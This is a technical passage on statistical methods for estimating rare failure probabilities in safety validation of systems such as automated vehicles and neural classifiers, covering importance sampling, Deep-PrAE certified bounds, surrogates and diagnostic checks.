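All these methods approach failure gradually because a learner that has seen no failures has nothing to learn from. The cross-entropy method, for instance, fits its proposal to failing scenarios. If μ is 10⁻⁶, a first batch of 10,000 nominal runs has only about a 1% chance of containing a failure, and without one the method has nothing to fit. A falling threshold solves this cold-start problem only where lowering the score moves scenarios towards failure.

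A learner that does find failures can still fit them too tightly. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, work through the probability that a standard normal X exceeds 4. Values beyond 4 crowd just above it, so the best-fitting Gaussian by the cross-entropy criterion has a mean of 4.23 and a variance of only 0.047. For a Gaussian proposal with variance σ², the mean square of the importance sampling output contains the integral of p²/q, which far out behaves like

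exp(−x² + x²/(2σ²))

If σ² is below one half, this grows without limit and the estimator's variance is infinite, so the estimator has no valid error bar even though the fit is optimal. With σ² fixed at 1, the same criterion gives a good proposal, and the estimator's relative variance is about 4.5.

In this one-variable case, the effect would be small in practice because values above 5, where the weights start to become extremely large, account for less than 1% of μ. But repeated fitting with several inputs can shrink a proposal much further. When Lorek and colleagues let their mixtures shrink freely in the first training stage, the final estimate was zero or not a finite number in all 20 runs on four of their seven benchmarks.

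### Coverage first, then fitting

Lorek and colleagues treat the cold start and infinite variance as separate problems. The first stage is only for coverage, meaning that a good share of the draws should land in or near the failure set. It draws a batch from a mixture of Gaussians, keeps the most dangerous fifth, refits the mixture to those draws and repeats. Unlike the cross-entropy method, this stage ignores likelihood ratios, so a few large weights cannot dominate the fit. The second stage starts from a mixture that already produces failures and uses likelihood ratios to bring it closer to q*.

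Throughout the second stage, the covariance of every Gaussian in the mixture must exceed half the nominal covariance in every direction. Lorek and colleagues prove that this floor is sufficient for finite variance. During the first stage, the program may temporarily lower the floor if progress stalls. The method produces an ordinary importance sampling estimate of μ.

The tests covered mathematical functions and an image classifier with random noise in its weights, using 100,000 runs per estimate. Each table entry gives the average estimate, with the reported relative spread in brackets. The cross-entropy column also has the covariance floor.

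| Problem | Inputs | Reference μ | Subset simulation | Cross-entropy | Coverage, then fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate failure regions | 2 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ (145%) | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ (0.8%) | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ (0.7%) |
| Powell function | 40 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ (59%) | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ (3%) | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ (4%) |
| Image classifier | 62 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ (49%) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ (60%) | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ (0.7%) |
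| Linear function | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ (39%) | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ (64%) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ (0.6%) |

On the linear function, the cross-entropy method's 20 estimates ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁴, even though the floor guaranteed finite variance. The largest accounts for almost the whole average, so the other 19 must average about 10⁻⁷, roughly 2,000 times too low. Lorek and colleagues acknowledge that finite variance does not make an estimate accurate at a fixed budget.

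The gap between the new method and subset simulation is probably exaggerated. A linear function is about the easiest case for subset simulation, and the ideal formula gives a relative error near 4% for 100,000 runs, compared with 21% for crude Monte Carlo. The reported spread of 39% suggests that subset simulation was run with poor settings. The new method also uses a batch of 25,000 scenarios in each training round, on top of the final 100,000 runs.

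The results also depend on the fitting criterion. The last column uses the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over the proposal's own draws instead of over failures. With the cross-entropy criterion in the second stage, the spread on the linear function rose from 0.6% to 19%, hardly better than crude Monte Carlo. The floor raised the spread of cross-entropy on the Powell function from 0.9% to 3%, but without it cross-entropy returned zero on the linear function and the classifier. Adding a normalizing flow on top of the mixture reduced the spread a little further, but the proof of finite variance then no longer applies.

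Neither the floor nor the second stage can add a failure mode that the first stage missed. But a population of samples searches more widely than individual gradient searches do. In a constructed example with three modes, 1,000 gradient searches from random starting points split almost evenly between two modes and never reached the third, while the coverage stage found all three. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) pursue the same goal without neural networks. They criticize earlier methods for moving a single proposal to the best sample so far, because this tends to settle on one mode. Their algorithm adapts many proposals at once and weights each sample against the average of all the proposals.

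Lorek and colleagues' guarantee holds only when the nominal distribution is Gaussian, and their mixtures become hard to fit when a scenario has many inputs. For the F-16's 1,200 inputs, each Gaussian in the mixture would have about 720,000 covariance values to estimate, several times the number of simulations the diffusion model used.

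## Learning the failure set and bounding the probability

None of the samplers described so far can show that it has found every failure mode, so its estimate of μ may be too low without any sign of it. For a safety case, an overestimate does less harm. Arief and colleagues therefore developed Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), which learns a set that contains the whole failure set and estimates the probability of that larger set. When the method's conditions hold, the result is an upper bound on μ, apart from sampling error.

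### The relaxed certificate

The ordinary efficiency certificate requires an estimate within a fraction ε of μ, above or below, with probability at least 1−δ, from a limited number of runs. The relaxed certificate keeps the limit on the number of runs but restricts only errors on the low side:

P(μ̂ < μ − εμ) ≤ δ

With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, an estimate may fall more than 10% below μ at most 5% of the time, but it may exceed μ by any amount. An estimator that always returned 1 would satisfy the definition without running any simulations, so a certified bound can be useless. To show how loose the upper bound is, Arief and colleagues also compute a lower bound from a learned set that lies entirely inside the failure set.

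Let S be the failure set and S̄ a set that contains it. Then P(S̄) is at least μ, and an efficient estimate of P(S̄) meets the relaxed certificate for μ. The tester has to learn a set that is certain to contain every failure, then find all of its dominating points. Finding them is possible because the tester built S̄ and can analyse it, whereas the real system is a black box.

A learned model can affect an estimate of μ in two ways, by choosing where to sample and by deciding which scenarios count as failures. If it chooses the sampling region badly, the variance rises. Huang, Lam and Zhao (2018), in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Structural Information*, worked out by how much for a forerunner of Deep-PrAE. Their method draws scenarios uniformly from a box, takes the failing scenario nearest the mean as an approximate dominating point, and centres a Gaussian proposal there. For a convex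 failure set and standard normal inputs, they prove that

E[Z²] ≤ exp(−r² + d²)

where r is the distance from the mean to the true dominating point and d is the distance between the true and approximate points. An error of one standard deviation multiplies the bound by 2.7, and an error of three multiplies it by about 8,100. With 100 inputs, being off by just 0.3 in each gives d = 3. The estimate is still unbiased, because the real system decides what counts as a failure. If a learned model makes that decision instead, its mistakes shift the estimate itself, and further sampling can't correct them. Deep-PrAE does let a learned model decide, but arranges for all its mistakes to be in the safe direction.

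### Monotone failures

Suppose one car follows another and a scenario has two random inputs: how hard the car in front brakes, and how long the following car's software takes to detect it. If the car crashes when the braking is 6 m/s² and the delay is 0.8 seconds, it should also crash at 7 m/s² and 0.9 seconds. Arief and colleagues call a failure set orthogonally monotone if raising one or more inputs of a failing scenario always gives another failing scenario.

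Each safe run then rules out failure in a whole rectangle of scenarios. If the car stays safe with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.6 seconds, it also stays safe whenever the braking is no harder and the delay no longer. The known safe region is the union of these rectangles, and every scenario outside it counts as a failure, tested or not. With two more safe runs, at 8 m/s² and 0.2 seconds and at 3 m/s² and 1.0 seconds, a scenario at 6 m/s² and 0.4 seconds lies outside all three rectangles, so it counts as a failure even though it may be harmless.

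The known safe region cannot contain a failing scenario. If it did, that scenario would lie in the rectangle of some safe run, and that run would also have to fail because its inputs are at least as high. The false-negative rate is therefore zero for any number of runs, however they are chosen. Failing runs give the lower bound in the same way. If a run crashes at 6 m/s² and 0.8 seconds, every scenario at least as extreme in both inputs also fails.

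Structural engineers use the same principle. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024) derives deterministic bounds on a failure probability from monotonicity, then uses surrogates of the failure boundary to choose new runs that narrow the gap between them. The bounds can be calculated exactly only in low dimensions, and other cases need special numerical methods.

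With this approach, missing a failure mode makes the upper bound too loose instead of making the estimate too low. In the earlier system, which fails if X ≥ 4 or X ≤ −4, suppose the tester knows that larger disturbances are more dangerous in both directions. If the safe runs reach 3.9 on the right but only −2.5 on the left, the upper bound is P(X > 3.9) + P(X < −2.5), or 6.3 × 10⁻³. This is about a hundred times the true value, whereas the one-sided importance sampler gave half the true value. Nearly all of the bound comes from the left, so the tester can see where to test next. One more safe run, at −3.9, lowers the bound to 9.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 1.5 times the true value.

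### Deep-PrAE step by step

The rectangles alone already define a valid outer set, and Arief and colleagues call the method that uses it directly the "lazy learner". Its boundary is jagged, however, and many of the corners become dominating points. Each needs its own component in the proposal, which raises the variance. Deep-PrAE uses a neural network to smooth the boundary:

1. Collect failing and safe runs with any sampler, such as the cross-entropy method or splitting. Runs close to the failure boundary are the most useful.
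2. Train a classifier on them that gives each scenario a number from 0 to 1. Scenarios at or above a threshold, initially 0.5, count as failures.
3. Move the threshold to the highest value at which every scenario classified as safe lies inside the known safe region.
4. Find all the dominating points of the learned failure set, using a solver for the repeated search of the classical recipe.
5. Sample from an equal mixture of Gaussians centred on these points. Compute the importance sampling estimate, with the classifier deciding which draws are failures.

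Steps 3 and 4 have to cover every possible scenario, including those that nobody has simulated. This is feasible because the network consists of linear operations and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. A solver can represent such a network exactly as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron that computes y = max(x, 0), the program adds a variable z that is either 0 or 1, a large constant M, and four constraints:

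y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Mz, y ≤ x + M(1−z)

The constraints force y to be 0 when z is 0 and to equal x when z is 1, so the program needs one binary variable per neuron.

In step 3, the solver looks for a scenario that the classifier labels safe but that lies outside every rectangle. If it finds one, the threshold is too high. To establish the guarantee, the solver must prove that no such scenario remains, not just fail to find one. Only the outermost safe runs are needed, since a rectangle inside another covers no additional scenarios. The tester can discard more safe runs to save time, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

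Step 5 runs the classifier instead of the simulator. Its result is still a statistical estimate of P(S̄), so a tester who wants to report a bound should use the upper end of the confidence interval. Arief and colleagues also tried a variant that keeps the same proposal but runs the real system on every draw. This gives an ordinary unbiased estimate of μ, without a certificate.

### Two experiments

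The two-variable experiment used a failure set with two dominating points. The failure probabilities were extremely small, such as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ at one setting. Deep-PrAE used 10,000 samples to learn the failure set and another 20,000 to estimate the probability. Arief and colleagues took the learning samples from a cross-entropy search with a single Gaussian, which had found only one of the dominating points. They calculated the true probabilities by importance sampling with full knowledge of the failure set.

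| Method | Compared with the true value | Relative error computed from the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, one Gaussian | About 50% too low | Under 5%, except at the rarest setting |
| Adaptive splitting | 30–40% too low | Not compared here |
| Cross-entropy, two Gaussians | Close | Not compared here |
| Deep-PrAE proposal, real system | Close | Not compared here |
| Deep-PrAE bounds | Always on the correct side | About 40% at the rarest setting |
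| Lazy-learner upper bound | Valid, but up to 100 times looser than Deep-PrAE's | Over 500% at the rarest setting |

The bounds remained valid despite the poor learning sample, because any region without safe runs counts as failing. The two-component cross-entropy search did as well as the Deep-PrAE proposal, but a tester would have to know that two components were enough.

A probability of 10⁻²⁴ corresponds to a disturbance of about ten standard deviations. Estimating a probability this small is a severe test of the algorithm, but nobody could check that real noise is still Gaussian so far from its mean.

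It is odd that the lazy learner's bound is looser than Deep-PrAE's. Deep-PrAE's learned set contains the lazy learner's set by construction, so when both are learned from the same safe runs, Deep-PrAE's set can't have the lower true probability. Arief and colleagues attribute the looseness to redundant dominating points, of which the lazy learner had 64 in one example where Deep-PrAE found the correct two. The likely cause is therefore sampling error, perhaps along with safe runs discarded to save time. Deep-PrAE's advantage is that its set is easier to sample from, though slightly larger.

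The second experiment estimated how often an automated vehicle would hit the car it was following. Every four seconds for a minute, the simulation drew a new throttle setting for the lead car from a Gaussian centred on the previous setting, which gave 15 random inputs. The Intelligent Driver Model controlled the automated vehicle, whose maximum braking was set between 2 and 4 m/s². In the crash that Arief and colleagues show, the lead car braked harder than the follower could.

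With 10,000 samples per method, crude Monte Carlo found no crashes. At the least rare setting, Deep-PrAE's learned set had 42 dominating points, while the lazy learner's had 5,644 and took four times as long to find them. Deep-PrAE's relative error was a third of the lazy learner's, and its bounds were about four orders of magnitude tighter. The single-Gaussian cross-entropy method and adaptive splitting gave stable estimates, but both were lower than the estimates from a 64-component cross-entropy mixture and from the Deep-PrAE proposal with the real system. Arief and colleagues conclude that the first two methods underestimated the probability. That is plausible, but the true value is unknown, so this experiment can't confirm that the bounds were correct.

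According to the Deep-PrAE paper, checking whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ would take Deep-PrAE 1,000 simulation runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for crude Monte Carlo. The 3.7 months looks too low. Even at a tenth of a second per run, that is only enough time for about 100 million runs, which would produce one crash on average at a rate of 10⁻⁸. But the 1% relative error quoted for Deep-PrAE is the sampling error in P(S̄), and P(S̄) itself may be far above the true crash rate μ.

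### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee depends on monotonicity, and the evidence for it in the driving test is limited. Arief and colleagues plotted crashes against each pair of the first five inputs, which is 10 of the 105 possible pairs, while holding the other inputs constant. The crash regions looked monotone in all 10 plots, once inputs where lower values are more dangerous were reversed. But the paper describes this test only as close to monotone, so the strict guarantee does not cover it. Early braking by the lead car may break monotonicity, because it also slows the follower and could make later braking less dangerous.

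Learned driving software could violate monotonicity much more seriously. Suppose an emergency system activates only when the car in front brakes harder than 7 m/s². The following car might avoid a crash at 8 m/s² with a delay of 0.8 seconds, but crash at 6 m/s² with a delay of 0.7 seconds. The crash lies inside the safe run's rectangle, so the classifier could treat it and similar crashes as safe, and the supposed upper bound could fall below μ.

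A tester can check for such violations, because one failing run that is milder in every input than some safe run disproves monotonicity. Finding none is weaker evidence for monotonicity when there are many inputs. With 15 independent inputs, only about one pair of random runs in 16,000 can be compared, because in every other pair each run is milder than the other in some input. The tester also has to know which direction of each input is dangerous, which is hard to determine for sensor noise that can shift a perceived position either way.

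Even if failures are monotone, the bound may be too loose to use. Suppose a system has two standard normal inputs and fails when their sum is at least 6, so its failure probability μ is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Six safe runs spaced evenly along the failure boundary give a bound of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵, about six times too high. Sixty would bring it to within about 20% of μ. The number of runs needed to cover the boundary grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Arief and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the region that the lazy learner wrongly counts as failing, measured under the distribution used for learning. With n learning runs and d inputs, this limit shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), so halving it for 15 inputs would take about 33,000 times as many runs. Actual performance may be better than this worst case, but the method looks unsuitable for scenarios with hundreds of inputs unless only a few of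 them matter.

Arief and colleagues reply that monotonicity is a first step towards a theory for black-box systems. They note that the cross-entropy method and splitting can underestimate the failure probability even when failures are monotone, a case where Deep-PrAE is provably safe. For other systems, they suggest training a network to map scenarios into a space where failures are monotone. They have not tried this, and an error in the learned map would undermine the guarantee just as wrongly assuming monotonicity in the original inputs would. To tighten the bound, they propose alternating between learning and estimation so that new runs land near the failure boundary.

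Their experiments also used Gaussian noise throughout. Arief, Bai and colleagues extend the theory to most light-tailed distributions in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) by replacing shifted Gaussians with exponential tilting. Tilting requires a formula for the average of exp(sᵀx) under the nominal distribution, which many multivariate distributions lack. For those, they suggest approximating the distribution with a mixture of Gaussians. The theory would still not cover a heavy-tailed sensor error.

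This longer paper adds two tests in which failures really are monotone. In one, the system fails if the vector of five Gaussian inputs lies further than a set distance from its mean, so every point on a sphere is a dominating point. At a failure probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, cross-entropy searches with 25, 50 and 75 Gaussians all underestimated the probability, although their computed errors were already small after 20,000 samples. Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds with networks of 10, 15 and 20 hidden neurons, and the larger networks gave tighter bounds. These networks approximated the sphere with flat faces, so they had only 49, 80 and 153 dominating points.

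The other test estimated how often a ten-step random walk exceeds a set level. The bounds were valid and at most 2.5 times too high. Using 17,500 of the 30,000 samples for learning gave a tighter bound than using fewer. These two tests support the guarantee better than the driving experiment does, because their monotonicity is certain and their true values are known.

Some other methods assume less about the shape of the failure set. Arief and colleagues compare their work with one such method, by Deo and Murthy. It requires in effect that an extreme failing scenario still fails when the tester scales up all its inputs together, but it also needs a risk function that grows at a known rate.

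*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a function from a few evaluations, to bound the failure probability of a black-box model. The method learns a region that "largely contains" the failures, approximates it with polytopes (shapes with flat faces) and uses their volume to build a uniform sampling distribution. The tester must be able to calculate the probability densities, and the nominal distribution must be confined to the candidate set under study. Because the learned region may miss some failures, it lacks the zero false-negative rate that Deep-PrAE gets from monotonicity.

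### When the model itself is known

Monotonicity is unnecessary if the failure criterion depends directly on a neural network or random forest whose parameters the tester has. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the probability that such a model's output exceeds a threshold when its inputs are Gaussian. The method searches for dominating points using the model itself, so it doesn't need to learn the failure set and introduces no classification error. The search ends only when the solver has proved that no failing input lies outside the half-spaces defined by the dominating points already found.

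The mixed-integer program can include convolution, pooling and normalisation layers as well as ReLUs. For a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, the program uses a yes-or-no variable for each question in a tree, such as whether the third input is below 2.5. The answers determine which leaf of each tree applies, and a constraint requires the weighted average of the leaf values to reach the threshold. The size of the program grows linearly with the number of neurons or tree nodes, but the solution time can grow exponentially.

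Bai and colleagues prove that the resulting mixture of Gaussians is logarithmically efficient for piecewise linear models as the threshold rises. The theorem assumes that the output can exceed any threshold. A forest's output has a maximum, so the evidence for forests comes from experiments.

In small tests with two inputs, the solver found the first dominating point of networks with 150 to 200 neurons in less than half a second. One test had two separate failure regions, and the search found both regions for the network and for the forest. The tests compared the method with uniform sampling over a box, which is a weak baseline. As failures became rarer in a network with a single failure region, the standard deviation of one run's output rose from 2.5μ to 10μ with the method and from 5μ to 55μ with uniform sampling.

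A more realistic test used two classifiers of telescope images, with each image described by ten numerical features. A forest of ten trees classified 85.6% of the test images correctly, and a network with 40 hidden neurons classified 87% correctly. Bai and colleagues added Gaussian noise to a correctly classified image and estimated how often the answer changed. The search found 53 dominating points for the forest and 217 for the network, and 50,000 samples then gave narrow confidence intervals. A narrow interval is more trustworthy here than for a black box, because the search has ruled out a missed failure region.

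The main obstacle is size. A network with 40 hidden neurons and ten inputs already has 217 dominating points, so a perception network with millions of neurons is far too large for this method. In the earlier test on handwritten digits with 784 inputs, a week of computing produced only the first 100 points. Bai and colleagues also leave out the rest of the machine. In a driving system, planning software acts on the perception network's output, and that action changes the network's next input. A program for a whole drive would need a copy of the network for every timestep, along with equations for the vehicle's movement that are usually not piecewise linear. They describe the work as a first step for this reason, and for now it suits small components tested on their own.

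### Surrogates without a certificate

When a system has many inputs and its simulator is slow, testers often replace most runs with a surrogate model and accept that it may err in either direction. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a surrogate to choose where to test next. On a simulated system with a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, around 9% of the method's runs failed, compared with 0.041% for crude Monte Carlo. Its estimate also varied less and needed fewer samples. When failures were common, at 15% of runs, the two methods performed about equally well.

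Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, extended the idea to 100 inputs. An accurate surrogate for the whole input space would take too many runs, so they improve it only where the current proposal samples. Their method starts with a neural network trained on 512 simulations from the nominal distribution, and each round then has three steps:

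1. Draw 10,000 candidate scenarios from the current proposal.
2. Select 70 that the surrogate places close to the failure boundary and that differ from one another and from earlier runs. To measure how different they are, the network first compresses the 100 inputs to ten numbers. Simulate only these 70.
3. Retrain the surrogate on the enlarged data and use it to refit the proposal, in the manner of the cross-entropy method.

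The final estimate uses importance sampling, with the surrogate deciding which draws are failures. Gao and Karniadakis compared it with a version that chose its simulations at random from the candidates. The table gives average estimates over 50 repetitions:

| Problem | Inputs | Reference μ | Selected simulations | Random simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four failure modes | 2 | 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
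| Diffusion through a random material | 100 | 1.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Heating by a random source | 100 | 5.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Heat flow through a random material | 100 | 7.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.57 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ |

For the problems with 100 inputs, the reported number of simulations per estimate was about 220, compared with about 4,200 for the same sampler without a surrogate. But the 220 includes only a fiftieth of the 512 initial simulations, which were shared across all 50 repetitions. A tester who needs one estimate would run about 720 simulations, so the surrogate reduces the number by a factor of about six instead of nineteen. The repetitions also share one initial surrogate, so the variation between their estimates doesn't show how much the estimate depends on that surrogate.

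A surrogate can bias an estimate even when repeated runs agree closely. On the diffusion problem, the random version's estimates varied by only 7% between repetitions but averaged 22% too low. An older method based on a Gaussian process did worse on the same problem. It met its standard stopping rule after 220 simulations and returned a failure probability of zero.

Gao and Karniadakis prove that the expected error is at most the sum of two terms, one for the surrogate's mistakes and one for sampling error. The proof assumes that likelihood ratios are bounded and that the proposal puts little probability very close to the failure boundary. The bound shows where errors come from, but testers can't report a number from it because it contains constants they don't know. Unlike the error in Deep-PrAE's learned set, a surrogate's error can lower the estimate as easily as raise it.

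These test problems were also easier than driving software. Their outcomes were smooth functions of the inputs, so a surrogate trained on ordinary cases could indicate the direction of failure before any failure had been observed. Gao and Karniadakis also chose the number of mixture components to match the number of dominant failure modes, which someone testing a black box wouldn't know.

A tester can remove the bias by running the real system on scenarios from the final proposal and using the surrogate only to decide where to sample. If the relative variance is about 5, as with the good proposals in earlier examples, 500 real runs give a relative standard error of about 10%. The real runs correct the surrogate's misclassifications wherever the proposal samples, but the estimate still omits any failure mode the proposal never reaches.

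## Choosing a method and checking the estimate

A tester should start with a few thousand crude Monte Carlo runs. If at least about one run in a thousand fails, crude Monte Carlo is probably good enough, as it was for OpenPilot. If failures are rarer, the tester can still learn from these runs how long a simulation takes and how the score behaves, and can later use them as an independent check on the more elaborate method.

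### What each method needs

The table starts from what the tester has. Several rows usually apply at once.

| The tester has | Methods that remain | Condition | Sign that the condition has broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | Crude Monte Carlo, perhaps with a learned control variate | Enough runs to see failures; for the control, high recall and precision | Few or no failures; a control coefficient that changes from sample to sample |
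| A trustworthy score | Splitting | Falling scores lead towards every failure mode that matters | Two scores, or two repetitions, give different estimates; many runs tie |
| Scenario likelihoods, usually with a score | Importance sampling, with a proposal from the cross-entropy method or a coverage-first search | The proposal reaches every failure mode that matters | A few runs have most of the weight; a missed mode often gives no sign |
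| A simulator that can restart mid-run | Splitting in time | The saved state includes the software's stored data | A restarted run with unchanged random numbers departs from the original |
| A good surrogate and scenario likelihoods | Changing only the critical moments; surrogate-guided proposals | The surrogate predicts danger wherever the real system is in danger | The real system fails where the surrogate predicts safety |
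| Monotone failures | Deep-PrAE's upper bound | Making an input more dangerous never makes a failing scenario safe | A failing run is milder in every input than some safe run |
| A handful of random inputs | Gaussian mixtures centred on dominating points | The search has found all the important points | New failures turn up far from every point in the mixture |
| Hundreds of random inputs | Splitting; state-dependent proposals; changing only the critical moments | Copies spread out, or likelihood ratios stay moderate | Copies stay close to their originals; weights collapse |

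For driving software with hundreds of inputs and a good measure of how close a run is to failure, splitting is a reasonable first choice because it doesn't use importance weights, which can collapse. If a surrogate closely resembles the vehicle, changing the sampling only at critical moments can save far more runs. A failure search such as adaptive stress testing is worth running alongside either method because it may find a kind of failure that the estimator never sampled.

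### Checks on the weights

The usual check on an importance sampling estimate is the effective sample size (ESS). For runs with weights w₁, w₂, … it is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Suppose ten runs fail. If all ten have the same weight, the ESS is 10. If nine have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 21, the weights add up to 30 and their squares to 450, so the ESS is 900/450 = 2. The estimate is then about as precise as a crude Monte Carlo estimate based on two failures. In general, the relative standard error computed from n runs is √(1/ESS − 1/n), or roughly 1/√ESS when n is much larger than the ESS.

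These sums should include only the failing runs. *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017) compares this output-weighted ESS with the plain ESS, which uses every run. In its experiments, an output-weighted ESS close to one usually meant a poor estimate, but a plain ESS close to one did not necessarily mean that. The earlier example, with the proposal N(4,1) and failures at X ≥ 4, shows why. Safe runs near zero have very large weights, so the plain ESS of 10,000 runs is typically only about ten. But those runs contribute nothing to the estimate, and the ESS of the failing runs is about 1,800.

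A simpler check is the largest weight's share of the total, which is 21/30, or 70%, in the example with ten failures. When n is large, the relative standard error can't be much smaller than this share. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case from Waymo, the self-driving car company. The data had 38 events of one kind, all with small weights, and one event of another kind with a large weight. Adding that event raised the estimated rate from 231 to 385 in rescaled units, so it made up 40% of the total.

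Both checks detect weight collapse but not a missed failure mode. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) points out that this is because such measures use only the weights and ignore where the samples lie. If the system also fails at X ≤ −4, the N(4,1) sample will almost certainly miss that region, but its ESS is still about 1,800 and its largest weight only 0.1% of the total.

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, proves that the problem is general for neural networks that learn to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant. Sampling failures is one such task, with μ as the unknown constant. If the sampler reproduces part of the target exactly and never visits the rest, all its weights are equal and the ESS takes its maximum value, however much is missing. In one test, a sampler that covered one component of an eight-component mixture had an ESS of 99% of the sample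 size while missing 87% of the probability. Trained networks that covered two of the eight components had an ESS of 91% to 97% and missed 78% to 87% of the probability. A sampler that covers more of the target but fits it poorly can therefore have a lower ESS than one that fits only a small part well.

### Repeating the whole procedure

The next check is to repeat everything from a new random start, including the search for a proposal or the training of a network. If only the final sampling is new, every repetition is likely to miss the same failures. The spread of the results measures error better than the error formula for a single run, especially for splitting, where copies are correlated.

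Repeating the estimate can reveal a failure mode that the method finds only some of the time. In Breitung's first example, 77 of 100 subset simulation runs missed the main failure region, so the chance that ten repetitions all miss it is about 7%. In the constructed driving example, however, the software's missed detections appeared in only about 3% of splitting estimates, so there is a 74% chance that ten repetitions all miss them and give similar values that are six times too low.

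Comparing estimates across repetitions can miss an error they all share. In the two-sided example, about half the repetitions of the cross-entropy search would end on the right and half on the left, and all would give half the true value. Listing where the failing scenarios lie would reveal the problem.

The tester should therefore count the kinds of failure found as the number of repetitions grows. Xu uses a similar test for searches from many starting points. It compares the number and total probability of the modes found by all the starts with those found by a quarter of them. It also measures how much of the probability lies in modes that only one start reached, since many such modes suggest that others remain undiscovered. The check cleared 16 of 60 test configurations, and 15 of those 16 had estimated the missing probability to within 0.01. In the exception, 32 starts found four of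 eight modes, and a quarter of the starts had found the same four, so nothing seemed to be missing.

If each start reaches a mode with probability α, then R independent starts all miss it with probability (1−α)^R. A 95% chance of finding the mode takes about 3/α starts. If only one start in a thousand reaches it, that is about 3,000 starts, however large the mode's share of μ.

### Comparing methods that fail differently

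A second method can expose a missed mode if it doesn't share the first method's weakness. In the two-sided example, splitting with |X| as the score would give about twice the importance sampling estimate, which shows that importance sampling missed half of μ.

Methods can agree because they share a fault, such as a misleading score. A comparison is more informative if the methods use different scores, surrogates and starting samples. Crude Monte Carlo is the most independent choice, though it may be feasible only for a milder event, such as a near miss. Agreement on near misses doesn't rule out crashes that occur without a near miss first.

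The comparison must also be precise enough to reveal a missed failure mode. If one estimate has a standard error of 4% and the other 30%, a mode that accounts for a third of μ could go unnoticed.

### Planting a failure

A tester can also add a failure whose probability is known and see whether the method finds it. For example, the tester could alter the driving software so that it ignores the car ahead whenever one sensor error exceeds 4.75 standard deviations. If the error is Gaussian, this has probability 10⁻⁶. If the fault always causes a crash and overlaps little with other failures, the estimate should rise by about 10⁻⁶. If it stays at 2 × 10⁻⁷, the method has missed a failure mode five times as likely as all the failures it reported combined.

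Whoever tunes the method should not know where the planted fault is. It also helps to plant several kinds of fault, including some that develop gradually and some that give no warning in the score. A method that finds ten out of ten planted faults has, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 74% for faults like these. The real failures may be harder to find than the planted ones, so finding the planted faults is weaker evidence for a method than missing them is against it.

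Xu tested the checks in a similar way, on twelve samplers with known faults. A standard reference method detected nothing missing even when up to 64% of the probability was in the wrong modes. Correct weights would repair that fault in an estimate of μ, but the test shows that a sampler can pass a check simply because the check doesn't measure its fault.

None of these checks proves that an estimate is complete. Xu shows that for any finite set of evaluations, two targets can look the same at every tested point even though the sampler misses almost none of one and almost all of the other. Ruling out an unseen mode requires an assumption about the system, such as the monotonicity that the certified upper bounds rely on.

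### Intervals with few failures

Crude Monte Carlo often produces few failures or none. If each run fails with probability μ, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1−μ)ⁿ, or about e^(−nμ). This falls to 5% when nμ is about 3, so a tester who sees no failures can state with 95% confidence that μ is at most about 3/n. Showing that μ is at most 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about 3 million runs without a failure. Even a system whose true failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the target, has only a 22% chance of passing this test.

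The table gives the 95% upper limit on μ after various numbers of failures, along with the usual normal approximation:

| Failures in n runs | Exact upper limit | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 2.6/n |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 8.7/n |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 15.2/n |
| 30 | 40.7/n | 39.0/n |

Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, examine how reliable such intervals are when μ may be arbitrarily small. The normal interval can contain μ much less often than it should. If 3 million runs produce three failures on average, a nominal 95% interval contains μ only about 80% of the time. Wilson's interval, a common improvement, usually does well but has no guarantee either. The exact interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution, is always valid but somewhat too wide. Bai and Lam recommend it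 when the confidence level has to hold. With no failures in n runs, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% exact interval is 3.7/n, because the allowed error on that side is only 2.5%.

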